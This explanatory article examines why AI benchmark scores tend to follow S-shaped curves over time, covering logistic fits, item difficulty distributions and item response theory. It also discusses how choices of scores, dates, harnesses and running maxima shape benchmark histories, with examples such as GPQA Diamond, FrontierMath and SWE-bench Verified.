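# The shape of progress on a single AI benchmark: S-curves, floors, ceilings and exceptions

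## Benchmark scores over time and the S-shaped curve

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a rule for scoring the responses, that researchers use to compare AI systems. Raji and colleagues, in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), define it as one or more datasets and a metric that together represent a task or ability and that a research community has adopted as a shared framework for comparison. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems in AI evaluation, adds to this definition the requirement that the test data be distinct from the training data. Each question or task is an *item*. The metric counts successes and failures across the items and combines them into one number, the *score*, which is most often the percentage of items correct.

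One example is GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four answer choices. Its makers wrote the questions so that a web search would not be enough to answer them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks and collects results, tests most models on it 16 times and reports the mean score. For Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that mean was 55%, while Anthropic reported 65%. Epoch AI attributes the gap to differences in evaluation settings. A score therefore depends on both the model and its *harness*, meaning the prompts, tools and software used to run the test.

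A score history plots each model's score against its release date. The points form a cloud because companies release small, cheap models alongside their best ones. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities over past year*, for example, GPT-5 scores 85% on GPQA Diamond, while GPT-5 nano, released the same day, scores about 66%. The *frontier score* is the upper edge of the cloud, the best score that any system has reached by a given date. Krakauer (2026) calls this running maximum the frontier envelope in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. On Epoch AI's figures, it was 31% in June 2023 (GPT-4), 54% in June 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and 87% in July 2025 (Grok 4). A running maximum can't fall, so the frontier stays flat when new models score lower, as it did when GPT-5 scored 85% a month after Grok 4.

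The line has since gone nearly flat at the top. On 1 September 2026, the *GPQA Diamond* page of Vals AI, a company that tests models independently, listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 95.45%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 95.20% and Grok 4.6 with 94.70%. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models. This state is usually called *saturation*, meaning that the benchmark has stopped separating the best models from one another. It depends on the gaps between models rather than on how high the scores are. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) measures saturation with an index that compares the spread of scores with their uncertainty. On this index, MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, scores 0.92 (very high saturation), and Humanity's Last Exam, a newer and much harder set of questions, scores 0.22.

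### The claim

People who plot frontier scores often describe a line that barely moves at first, then climbs fast, then levels off near the top. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) reports that scores generally have a roughly sigmoidal (S-shaped) relationship with both time and computing power. GPQA Diamond scores show the climb and the plateau. FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics, is a better example of the slow start. Epoch AI's frontier score on it was 1% in June 2024, 2% in October 2024, 9% in December 2024, 19% in April 2025 and 25% in August 2025.

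Neither record is a complete S, and the largest survey of such records did not find one either. In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) used a clustering algorithm to sort 1,079 score histories from computer vision and language processing into three groups by shape: steady growth (460 histories), an early rise followed by a plateau (378), and a long flat stretch followed by a burst (241). Each shape could be part of an S, cut off by the dates at which the record begins and ends. But if all three patterns count as evidence of an S-curve, the claim that progress is S-shaped rules out very little. Testing it requires a specific formula and horizontal axis.

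### Date, compute and capability

Benchmark scores are plotted against any of three quantities, and a curve that is S-shaped against one may not be S-shaped against the others.

*Capability* is a single number for how able a model is, on a scale with no upper limit. Nobody observes it directly. Ho and colleagues estimate it from many benchmarks at once, by assuming that

$$\text{score} = \sigma(\alpha\,(C - D)), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

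where $C$ is the model's capability, $D$ the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha$ a slope peculiar to the benchmark. Here the S is an assumption of the method. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a plain-language account of the same work, describes the three regimes it produces: a model far below the benchmark's difficulty scores no better than guessing, one near it gains in proportion to its capability, and one far above it scores at or close to 100%.

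*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Ho and colleagues find that within a family of models that share a training recipe, capability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. The relation shifts between families because recipes improve. Their central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year, but the range around that estimate is very wide. They also note that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around five times less training compute. The two models are therefore close together on a chart by date but far apart on a chart by compute.

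*Date* is the release date of the model, which can be earlier than that of the benchmark. GPQA Diamond appeared in November 2023, but Epoch AI's history for it starts with a GPT-4 version from June of that year. If capability grows linearly with time, a benchmark that follows an S-curve against capability also follows one against date, with only the horizontal scale changed. Ho and colleagues estimate that frontier capability grows by 0.55 units a year, so a benchmark with $\alpha = 4$ would follow a logistic curve in time with a rate of $4 \times 0.55 = 2.2$ per year. A change in the pace of capability growth distorts the curve against date but not the curve against capability. Growth may have sped up in April 2024, when Ho and colleagues find a break from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, although their method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that contained none.

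From here on the horizontal axis is the date.

### The logistic curve

The standard S-shaped function, with four parameters, is

$$y = c + \frac{L - c}{1 + e^{-k(t - m)}}$$

where $y$ is the frontier score and $t$ the date in years. Take $c = 25\%$, $L = 95\%$, $m$ = 1 July 2024 and $k = 2$ per year.

The *floor* $c$ is the score a system gets without the skill under test. Guessing gives 25% when each item has four options and 50% when there are two equally common answers. When the model must produce an exact number, the floor is close to zero.

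The *ceiling* $L$ is the highest score reachable in practice. As Ott and colleagues point out, it may be below 100% even for a perfect system, because the answer key is wrong for some items. In the example, the ceiling is 95%.

The *midpoint* $m$ is the date at which the score is halfway between floor and ceiling. Halfway between 25 and 95 is 60, so the curve passes through 60% on 1 July 2024. (It passes through 50% some months earlier. "Half the items right" and "half the way up" coincide only if floor and ceiling add up to 100%.)

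The rate $k$ sets how steep the rise is. At the midpoint the curve climbs by $k(L-c)/4$, here $2 \times 70 / 4 = 35$ percentage points a year. One year after the midpoint the score is $25 + 70/(1+e^{-2})$, or 86.7%, and after two years it is 93.7%. One year before the midpoint it is 33.3%, and two years before, 26.3%. The curve is symmetric about its midpoint, so the score is 8.3 points above the floor a year before the midpoint and 8.3 points below the ceiling a year after.

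It helps to see what produces this particular S. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, describe the logistic curve as growth with a brake on it. Write $p = (y-c)/(L-c)$ for the share of the climb already done. Then

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = k\,p\,(1-p).$$

Early on, $1-p$ is close to 1, so $p$ grows almost exponentially. Later, the factor $1-p$ shrinks towards zero and growth slows towards zero as well.

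### The logit

Telling an S from a straight line or an exponential by eye is hard, and there is a transformation that makes it easier. The *logit* of a proportion is the logarithm of the odds:

$$\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

For the logistic curve, $p/(1-p) = e^{k(t-m)}$, so $\text{logit}(p) = k(t-m)$. This is a straight line in $t$ with slope $k$, and it crosses zero at the midpoint $m$. On this scale, a benchmark's score history looks bent if it isn't logistic.

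The table applies this to part of the GPQA Diamond frontier from Epoch AI's data, with the floor at 25% and the ceiling at 95%. The fourth column shows the example curve from above. Its parameters are round numbers rather than fitted values, and it is about six points too high in spring 2024.

| Release | Model | Frontier score | Example curve | Logit of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jul 2023 | Claude 2 (Anthropic) | 35% | 34% | −1.79 |
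| Nov 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo (OpenAI) | 42% | 40% | −1.14 |
| Feb 2024 | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 47% | 49% | −0.78 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 49% | 55% | −0.65 |
| Jun 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 54% | 59% | −0.35 |
| Sep 2024 | o1-mini (OpenAI) | 62% | 67% | 0.11 |
| Dec 2024 | o1 (OpenAI) | 77% | 75% | 1.06 |
| Mar 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 84% | 82% | 1.68 |
| Jul 2025 | Grok 4 (xAI) | 87% | 87% | 2.05 |

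The logits are not quite on a line. They rise by about 1.5 a year from Claude 2 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by about 2.3 a year from there to Grok 4. This increase is consistent with capability speeding up in 2024, but its size depends on the ceiling. With $L$ at 100%, the second rate drops to 1.9 and the first hardly changes. Logits are very sensitive near the floor and ceiling. Going from 50% to 55% of the range adds 0.20, while going from 90% to 95% adds 0.75, so an error of a point or two in the ceiling matters most for scores close to it, which are the ones people argue about.

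### Why a percentage has to flatten

A frontier score can't fall and can't pass 100%. Once it reaches 80%, it can gain at most 20 more points, so a rise of 20 points a year can last only one more year. The curve must therefore flatten eventually, regardless of how AI develops.

The commentary *Large language models are not improving exponentially* (2026) uses this against charts by Ethan Mollick, a management professor who had drawn exponential curves through four benchmarks. His curve for GDPval, which compares models with human experts, doubled every 237 days and stood at 87% on 5 March, so it would have passed 100% around 21 April. That objection is sound, but the commentary also takes the flattening of GPQA Diamond as evidence of "logistic, slowing improvement in AI", which doesn't follow. Steady growth in capability would produce the example curve above, which gains 27 points in the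 year after its midpoint and 7 in the year after that.

The upper limit on scores forces growth to stop, but it doesn't force growth to slow in proportion to the share of the climb that remains, as a logistic curve requires. Sandberg and colleagues show that other kinds of slowdown produce other S-shaped curves, some of them asymmetric. The Gompertz curve, for example, is steepest only 37% of the way up. The slowdown need not be gradual either. When Ho and colleagues replaced their sigmoid with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, the line predicted scores about as well, explaining 86.8% of the variance compared with the sigmoid's 86.4%. The upper limit has no bearing on the slow start, and a benchmark that is easy for the models of its day can begin halfway up.

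Rescaling scores against a baseline and human performance changes the labels on the vertical axis but not the shape of the curve. Contextual AI's *Plotting Progress in AI*, by Kiela, Thrush and colleagues (2023), updates a widely reproduced chart that sets each benchmark's first baseline at −1 and human performance at 0. If the baseline is 50% and humans score 90%, a model that scores 70% is plotted at −0.5. Human performance is not a ceiling, since models can and do exceed it.

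Drawing or judging one of these curves involves several decisions, and their order matters. The first is what shape to expect, which depends on how the difficulty of the items is spread. The second is whose scores to use and from which harness, since two careful sources can differ by ten points on the same model. The floor and ceiling come next, before the curve family, because a wrong ceiling can make a straight line of logits look curved or a curved one look straight. A usable estimate of how fast scores rose requires a fitted curve. The last decision is how far ahead to trust that curve, and GPQA Diamond gives reason for caution. Krakauer's logistic fit, on scores up to December 2025, levelled off at 92%, but by September 2026 four models on Vals AI's list had scored above 94%.

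## Why a spread of question difficulty produces an S-shape

Models tend to solve a benchmark's easy items first and its hard items last, so the score rises fastest while their capability is passing through the range of difficulty that contains the most items. If most items are of medium difficulty, with a few very easy and a few very hard, the score rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, forming an S. Item response theory, the statistics behind many human exams, formalizes this argument.

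### One item at a time

The simplest version is the Rasch model of 1960. It gives each AI model a capability $C$ and each item a difficulty $b_i$, both on the same scale, and sets

$$P(\text{item } i \text{ solved}) = \sigma(C - b_i),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the last section. A model whose capability equals the item's difficulty solves it half the time. One unit higher, it succeeds 73% of the time, and three units higher, 95%. Only the difference matters, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

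The two-parameter model, which Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CurveShift*, trace to Birnbaum (1968), adds a slope $a_i$ for each item:

$$P(\text{item } i \text{ solved}) = \sigma(a_i(C - b_i)).$$

With a slope of 1, capability has to rise by 4.4 units to take an item from a 10% chance of success to 90%. With a slope of 10 it has to rise by only 0.44 units. Items with a high slope are *sharp*: a model slightly too weak nearly always fails them, and one slightly stronger nearly always succeeds. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) gives the usual name for such a plot of success against capability, the item characteristic curve. (Multiple-choice items need another parameter for guessing, which the examples below leave out.)

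### From item curves to the score

The expected score is the average of the item curves:

$$S(C) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma(a_i(C - b_i)).$$

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, treat a benchmark as this kind of weighting. Each of the $n$ items puts a weight of $1/n$ at its difficulty, and the score is the model's success rate averaged under those weights. The people who choose the items therefore decide how much each difficulty counts, usually without meaning to.

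Now let the items be perfectly sharp. Each one flips from failed to solved as capability passes its difficulty, so the score is simply the share of items with $b_i$ below $C$. That share is the cumulative distribution of difficulty, $F(C)$. If capability starts at $C_0$ and rises by $g$ units a year, then

$$S(t) = F(C_0 + g t), \qquad \frac{dS}{dt} = g\, f(C_0 + g t),$$

where $f$ is the density of items at a given difficulty. The speed of the score is the speed of capability multiplied by the density of items at the point capability has reached.

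The table shows four benchmarks with sharp items as capability rises from −2 to 2 at one unit a year. Difficulties on the first follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Those on the second are spread evenly from −2 to 2. The third has half its items near −1.5 and half near 1.5. Difficulties on the fourth follow a Gumbel distribution with scale 1, which peaks at −1 and trails off slowly towards the hard end.

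| Year | Capability | Normal | Even | Two clusters | Long hard tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 2% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| 1 | −1 | 16% | 25% | 50% | 37% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 69% |
| 3 | 1 | 84% | 75% | 50% | 87% |
| 4 | 2 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 95% |

Capability grows at the same pace in every column. The normal distribution produces the S. The even spread produces a straight line that goes flat once no items are left. The two clusters produce a staircase, and a reader who saw only years 1 to 3 would conclude that progress had stalled. The hard tail produces a quick rise and a slow finish, and the one used here gives the lopsided Gompertz curve from the last section.

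The normal column is a cumulative normal curve, not a logistic one. With the horizontal scale adjusted to match, the two curves never differ by more than about one percentage point, which is less than the noise in most benchmark scores.

### What happens when items are not sharp

Real items are rarely perfectly sharp. A model may solve an item on one attempt and fail it on the next, and each item then contributes a gentle slope instead of a step. The effect is the same as adding a random amount to each item's difficulty. With a slope of 1 that random amount has a standard deviation of about 1.8 units, so it swamps the differences between the distributions in the table:

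| Capability | Normal | Even | Two clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 16% | 17% | 20% |
| −1 | 30% | 32% | 35% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 70% | 68% | 65% |
| 2 | 84% | 83% | 80% |

The staircase is gone, and no two columns are more than five points apart. The blur also slows the climb, so the first benchmark rises from 16% to 84% over the same four years instead of from 2% to 98%. Gaps in difficulty show up in a score history only if they are wide compared with the blur of the individual items.

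A benchmark's score curve therefore isn't enough to determine the difficulty of its items. A benchmark whose items all had the same difficulty and a slope of 1 would follow an exact logistic curve against capability, and so would a benchmark of perfectly sharp items whose difficulties followed a logistic distribution. Telling the two apart requires results for individual items. A model scoring 50% would solve every item on the first benchmark about half the time, while on the second it would always solve the same half of the items and never the rest.

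A benchmark can also hardly separate models at the flat ends of the curve. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) uses test information, a standard measure of how precisely a test estimates capability at each level. An item contributes most at the capability level that matches its difficulty. In the Rasch model, it contributes $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance of solving it. The steepness of the score curve is the average of these terms, so a benchmark separates models best where its score rises fastest.

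### How real benchmarks spread their items

The spread of difficulty need not be bell-shaped. It would tend towards a normal distribution if each item's difficulty were the sum of many small independent obstacles, but people choose benchmark items on purpose. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes designers as selecting a field's questions to span a range of difficulty and have verifiable answers. It also claims that models usually solve a large share of the items quickly, while a small hard tail stays unsolved for a long time. If so, the fourth column of the first table is more typical than the first column.

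Sun and colleagues measured the spread of item difficulty on 25 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, science, medicine and other fields. On most, they ran 12 language models, with 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters, up to 32 times per item. For benchmarks of agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps with tools), they used published results. They then fitted a Rasch model and rescaled the difficulties to run from 0 to 1. Unlike the plain failure rate, a Rasch model takes into account that a failure by a strong model is better evidence that an item is hard than a failure by a weak one.

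Sun and colleagues measure the average distance by which items would have to move to reach an even spread. On 10 of the 25 benchmarks it was at least 0.10, a tenth of the whole range. They treat an uneven spread as a fault because it gives some levels of difficulty extra weight, but it is close to a requirement for the S-shape. The other 15 benchmarks were below 0.10, which is closer to even than a bell curve with six standard deviations between 0 and 1, at about 0.12. Sharp items on those 15 would give a fairly straight climb, and most of any rounding at the ends would come from blur.

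They also looked for gaps, meaning stretches of difficulty with no items. Sun and colleagues prove that if a model improves only on tasks within a range of difficulty no wider than the benchmark's largest gap, no statistical test can reliably detect the improvement, no matter how many times the model takes the benchmark. The proof assumes the worst case, in which the improvement falls entirely within the gap. A general rise in capability would be easier to detect because it would still show on the items on either side.

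### One slope for a whole benchmark

Ho and colleagues designed their method for benchmarks that publish only total scores, as many do. Their formula from the last section is the two-parameter model with an entire benchmark in place of a single item. They fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks because the common scale depends on overlap. Two models that never took the same test can be compared only through other models that link their tests.

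The fit uses least squares, with a small penalty on extreme values. Doubling every slope while halving every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does adding the same constant to every capability and difficulty. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, the GPT-4 of March 2023 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77 and GPT-5 2.65.

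They interpret the slope $\alpha$ as a measure of how widely the difficulty of a benchmark's tasks is spread, and the derivation above shows why. If items are sharp and their difficulties have standard deviation $s$, the score follows a curve with a slope of about $1.8/s$. Take two imaginary benchmarks, both of difficulty 2. On the one with $\alpha = 4$, GPT-4o would score 28% and GPT-5 93%. On the one with $\alpha = 1$ they would score 44% and 66%. The first corresponds to a spread of 0.45 capability units, the second to a spread of 1.8. (The straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which fitted about as well as the sigmoid, is what sharp and evenly spread items would produce.)

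A low slope can also come from blurred items, and total scores don't show which cause is responsible, so it is safer to read $\alpha$ as the combined effect of spread in difficulty and blur.

The method helps explain the S-shape mostly by supporting the other premise, that capability rises steadily. The fit uses no dates, so nothing forces the frontier capabilities it produces to lie on a straight line against release date, but they roughly do. This support is weaker than it looks, because the capability scale is whichever one makes 38 logistic curves fit best, and assuming a different curve would stretch the scale differently. The fit's predictions were also uneven, explaining on average 81% of the variance on benchmarks with more than 40 scores and 71% on those with more than 25.

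### SWE-bench Verified: a test with task lengths

A better test starts from difficulties measured without AI models, and SWE-bench Verified makes one possible. It consists of 500 real bugs and feature requests from twelve open-source Python projects. The system under test has to write a patch, and the project's own tests decide whether the patch works. Human annotators estimated how long each task would take an experienced engineer who knew the code. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that the annotators put 39% of the tasks under 15 minutes, 52% between 15 minutes and an hour, 8% between one and four hours, and only three tasks above four hours.

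One suggestion is that these lengths are *lognormal*, meaning that their logarithms follow a normal distribution. The four bands allow a rough check. The shares below 15 minutes (39%) and below an hour (91%) imply a median of about 19 minutes and a standard deviation of about 1.2 doublings. A lognormal distribution with those values would put about one task in 500 above four hours, while the annotators put three in 500 there. The lognormal therefore fits reasonably well but slightly underestimates the share of long tasks, although four bands are too few to rule out many other distributions.

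METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, links task length to difficulty. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* uses a two-parameter model in which a task's difficulty is the logarithm of the time a human needs to complete it. An AI system's capability is then its *time horizon*, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. If the logarithm of the horizon grows steadily and task lengths are lognormal, the score on SWE-bench Verified should follow a cumulative normal curve over time, which is S-shaped.

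The S is wider when task length only loosely predicts success. If a model solved every SWE-bench Verified task shorter than its horizon and failed every longer one, its score would rise from 10% to 90% as its horizon grew from about 6 minutes to about 57, or about three doublings. But on METR's own set of software and research tasks, each doubling of length multiplies the odds of failure by only about 1.8. With the same slope on SWE-bench Verified, the horizon would have to grow from about one minute to about five hours, or about eight doublings, for the same rise in score.

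Most of the width in this calculation therefore comes from things other than task length. Some of it will be inconsistency by the models. Some will be difficulty that an estimate of fixing time doesn't capture, since one 20-minute bug can be much harder for a model than another. The estimates are also uncertain. Brand and Denain mention that METR had engineers fix six of the tasks as a check. Four of the six were in the band under 15 minutes, but they took the engineers 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Six tasks are too few to correct the whole set, and nobody has specified how well the engineers knew the code. The bands do increase with the size of the fix, though. The original patches changed an average of 5 lines in the shortest band, 14 in the next and 50 in the one- to four-hour band.

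The other approach is to estimate difficulty from the results. AIMS's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page from a Stanford laboratory, applies a Rasch model to the results of 134 systems on all 500 items, or 67,000 outcomes. The laboratory fitted the model to 80% of the outcomes and predicted the rest. Given one solved and one unsolved case picked at random, the chance that the model rated the solved case as more likely to be solved was 0.946 for the outcomes used in fitting and 0.941 for those held back. Random guessing would score 0.5.

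So one number per system and one per item are enough to rank most outcomes correctly, and the fit has barely overfitted. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the held-back outcomes came from systems and items that were already in the fitted data in other combinations. The fit would also score well on any set that contains some items nearly every system solves and others nearly every system fails, even if its finer structure were wrong. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026), which reached 0.937 with the same kind of model on agent tasks, adds that fitted difficulty may reflect strictness of marking, familiarity and noise as well as true difficulty. A faulty item that rejects correct patches, for example, will get a very high fitted difficulty.

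### EdgeBench and the effect of averaging

If the S-shape comes from the collection of items rather than any single item, it should become clearer as the collection grows. *EdgeBench* (2026), by ByteDance's Seed team, provides evidence of this, though it plots scores against the hours an agent has worked on a task rather than model release dates. The team gave five models 134 long tasks, including software projects, scientific analyses, formal proofs and games, with three 12-hour runs each, and recorded the best score so far throughout each run.

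Single tasks gave ragged curves. On one, an agent had to reconstruct a published analysis of a gravitational-wave signal. Only 27 of its 224 submissions improved the best score by at least a tenth of a point, and the biggest gain, from about 52 to 60, came between the fourth and fifth hours. Averaged over all 134 tasks, the curves became smooth, and

$$S(t) = \frac{S_{\max}}{1 + (t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}}$$

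explained at least 99.7% of the variance for every model. Here $S_{\max}$ is the level at which the curve flattens and $t_{\text{mid}}$ the time at which it is halfway there. This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of time. The fitting error fell steadily as the team averaged over more tasks, from one up to all 134.

The near-perfect fit is less informative than the trend in the error, because a curve with three free parameters will usually fit a smooth rising line very closely. The three S-shaped curves fit almost equally well, and clearly better than a straight line against the logarithm of time. On a 100-point scale, the typical error was 0.39 points for the logistic curve and 0.40 for both the cumulative normal and the Gompertz curve, compared with 0.72 for the straight line.

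The team attributes its S-curve to accumulated work rather than to a spread of difficulty. It argues that the solved parts of a task help the agent unlock the remaining parts, so progress is proportional both to what the agent has already solved and to what is left, which gives the logistic equation directly. To support this, the team compared one continuous 12-hour run with the best of six separate two-hour attempts on 17 tasks, and the continuous run scored 43.0 against 36.1. The comparison shows that accumulated work helps, but not whether it helps in the precise proportion that a logistic curve needs.

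The two explanations also make opposite assumptions about the tasks. The ByteDance derivation requires tasks to reach their halfway points at about the same time, whereas in the difficulty account the scatter of those points creates the S. The ByteDance team acknowledges that widely scattered halfway points could still produce a smooth S, though not an exactly logistic one, and that its data can't distinguish the logistic from the cumulative normal. It chose between them on theoretical grounds. The effect of averaging carries over to ordinary benchmarks, so a history based on a few dozen items can be expected to look lumpier than one based on thousands, even if the underlying process is the same.

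### When one scale of difficulty is not enough

The explanation so far assumes a single order of items from easy to hard, but the order that holds for people may not hold for models. METR found that task length predicts model failures well on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. On Video-MME, which asks questions about videos, the length of the video has little effect. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 81.7% on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, the success of OpenAI's o1 showed no significant relation to what the job paid. On GPQA Diamond, the time humans needed predicted model failure well at first, but the link weakened as models approached the top of the scale.

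Estimating difficulty from the models' own results avoids this problem, but Meng and colleagues point out that it makes the reasoning partly circular, because the same results define both which items are hard and how fast models are improving. They therefore used difficulty labels that people had assigned before any model attempted the items, and asked whether a single rising capability could account for progress at each level of difficulty.

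Recent models seem to improve mostly on the harder of METR's tasks. Most of this pattern can be explained without a new kind of progress, because a Rasch model with one rising capability reproduces it. Success rates on the easy tasks are already close to 100%, so they have little room to rise.

Meng and colleagues found a small departure from this pattern on LiveCodeBench. They estimated the capability of 66 models from the easy and medium problems only, then predicted their results on 350 hard ones. Models released after September 2024 did better than predicted by about 0.40 on the logit scale, enough to raise a success rate from 18% to 25%. This would make scores rise somewhat faster in the last part of the curve than the item difficulties suggest. The finding comes from one programming benchmark, and its cause is unclear because companies changed several things about how they trained and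 ran their models at around that time.

Capability may also have more than one dimension. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall capability predicted, and worse on GeoBench, a test of identifying where photos were taken. A related analysis they cite found two main components in benchmark scores, general capability and a profile of strong coding with weaker vision and mathematics, which its author named "Claudiness".

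A second skill changes the shape of the curve if the two skills improve at different times. Suppose half the items on a benchmark need mathematics and half need vision, the difficulty of each half has the normal spread from the first table, and vision runs four years behind mathematics. The score then gains 17 points in the third year, 8 in each of the next two, and 17 again in the sixth, even though both skills advance steadily and each half of the benchmark follows an S-curve on its own.

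## Assembling a benchmark's score history

The shapes in the last section came from the difficulty of the items and the growth of capability. A chart of real scores also depends on how someone collected them. Two people charting the same benchmark can get different slopes, or one can find a plateau where the other finds none.

### Which systems count

The public leaderboards for SWE-bench, the family of coding tests that includes SWE-bench Verified, accept any system that can write a patch, so the frontier can rise while the underlying models stay the same. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) examined 147 entries on two of these leaderboards. The design and origin of many remained unclear, because submitters don't have to document their systems in detail. The SWE-bench team later added a leaderboard called Bash Only, which runs every model in the same minimal harness, because it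 had originally wanted to compare language models.

Unreleased models also complicate a score history. In December 2024, the nonprofit ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI-1, its set of visual puzzles. The preview scored 76%, and 88% with 172 times as much computing power. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the o3 released to the public in April 2025 was a different model, which scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. GPT-4o, from the previous generation, scored 5%, according to ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024). On these scores alone, the top score rises about 10 points a month from GPT-4o to the preview, or about 4 points a month from GPT-4o to the released o3.

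Some leaderboards also limit cost. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, which covers a newer benchmark made of small games, shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, according to its notes. Taken literally, that limit would exclude every run of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the cheapest of which cost $17,332. Under a cost limit, the frontier can also rise because an existing level of performance has become cheaper.

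### Whose scores

Developers publish scores on launch day, using settings they choose. Independent evaluators run many models the same way, but usually later and on fewer benchmarks.

For GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI compared its own results with published scores for the best model from each of eight developers and found no statistically significant difference. Seven of the published scores came from the developers themselves. Six of those seven were higher than Epoch AI's, by at most 2.8 points, and the average gap across the seven was 1.1 points. These gaps are much smaller than the ten-point gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

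FrontierMath shows how much one disputed score can do. OpenAI claimed 25% for o3 in December 2024. Epoch AI's own test, which Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, dates to 18 April 2025, gave the released model about 10%, as Gülen (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"*. Epoch AI's frontier rose gradually and reached 25% only in August 2025. Adding OpenAI's figure would turn that climb into a jump in December followed by eight flat months. (Both o3 figures could be accurate, since the released model was not the one OpenAI had shown in December.)

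Published scores can also change after launch. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra and found five altered figures. One of them, the FrontierMath score for Anthropic's competing model Claude Fable 5.1, changed from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. A copy of the page is worth saving along with the number.

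Sometimes developers' own figures are the only option. Epoch AI relies on them for 14 of the 59 benchmarks in its capability index, most of them older tests such as MMLU and GSM8K. Developers also stop reporting scores on some benchmarks. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 but recommended SWE-bench Pro instead in February 2026, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Vals AI was still ranking models on SWE-bench Verified in September 2026, with Claude Opus 5 first at 97.0%.

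### Which date

Most histories plot each score at the model's release date. The test date would be misleading, because evaluators often test models long after their release. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), who forecast the scores of AI agents, define the release date as the day a model became officially available to the public.

Several versions of a model can share a name. Epoch AI's GPQA Diamond history has a GPT-4 Turbo from November 2023, while *Think Fast* (2026), a study of how well models perform without writing out their reasoning, lists one from April 2024. The example curve for GPQA Diamond climbs 35 points a year at its midpoint, so a five-month dating error there would put a score about 15 points off the curve.

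Plotting by release date also distorts the history when someone re-runs an old model in a newer harness. The improved score goes on the chart at the model's release date, which raises the past frontier and can make harness work from 2026 look like progress in 2025. Plotting by submission date instead makes an old model in a new harness look like a new advance.

### All models or only the running maximum

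The running maximum discards a lot of data. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) reports that METR's first study of time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), used 28 models. The 2026 paper re-analysed only the 15 that METR had labelled state of the art.

A running maximum rises in steps. Suppose models are improving by 35 points a year, but a new record comes only every six months. Each step is then 17.5 points high, and just before a new record the running maximum is almost that far behind what developers could achieve. Fitting a curve to its daily values will place the midpoint about three months late. Fitting only the record-setting scores avoids this.

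A flat stretch in the running maximum can mean that nobody released a strong model, or that several companies did and none beat the record. Keeping the weaker models on the chart in a paler colour helps readers tell which happened. An average over all models is a poor substitute for the maximum because it falls whenever companies release more small, cheap models. Pimpale and colleagues fit the relation between date and capability to frontier models only. They fit the relation between capability and score to all models, because they expect it to be the same for weak and strong ones.

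### Filling in the foot of the curve

Benchmarks usually come out when current models can already do some of the tasks. If the GPQA Diamond history began with the benchmark's publication in November 2023, its first point would be GPT-4 Turbo at 42%. By then, the example curve is already about a fifth of the way up and rising at two-thirds of its maximum speed. The chart would show an early rise and a plateau, but not the slow start before them.

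The remedy is back-filling, which means running older models on the new test and plotting them at their own release dates. METR introduced its time-horizon measure in 2025, but Kwa and colleagues report a trend going back to 2019. *Think Fast* covers 14 proprietary models from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.5 (April 2026). The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* charts progress since GPT-4o. The slow early part of the curve is very long on ARC-AGI-1, where GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. A history without GPT-3 would omit those four years.

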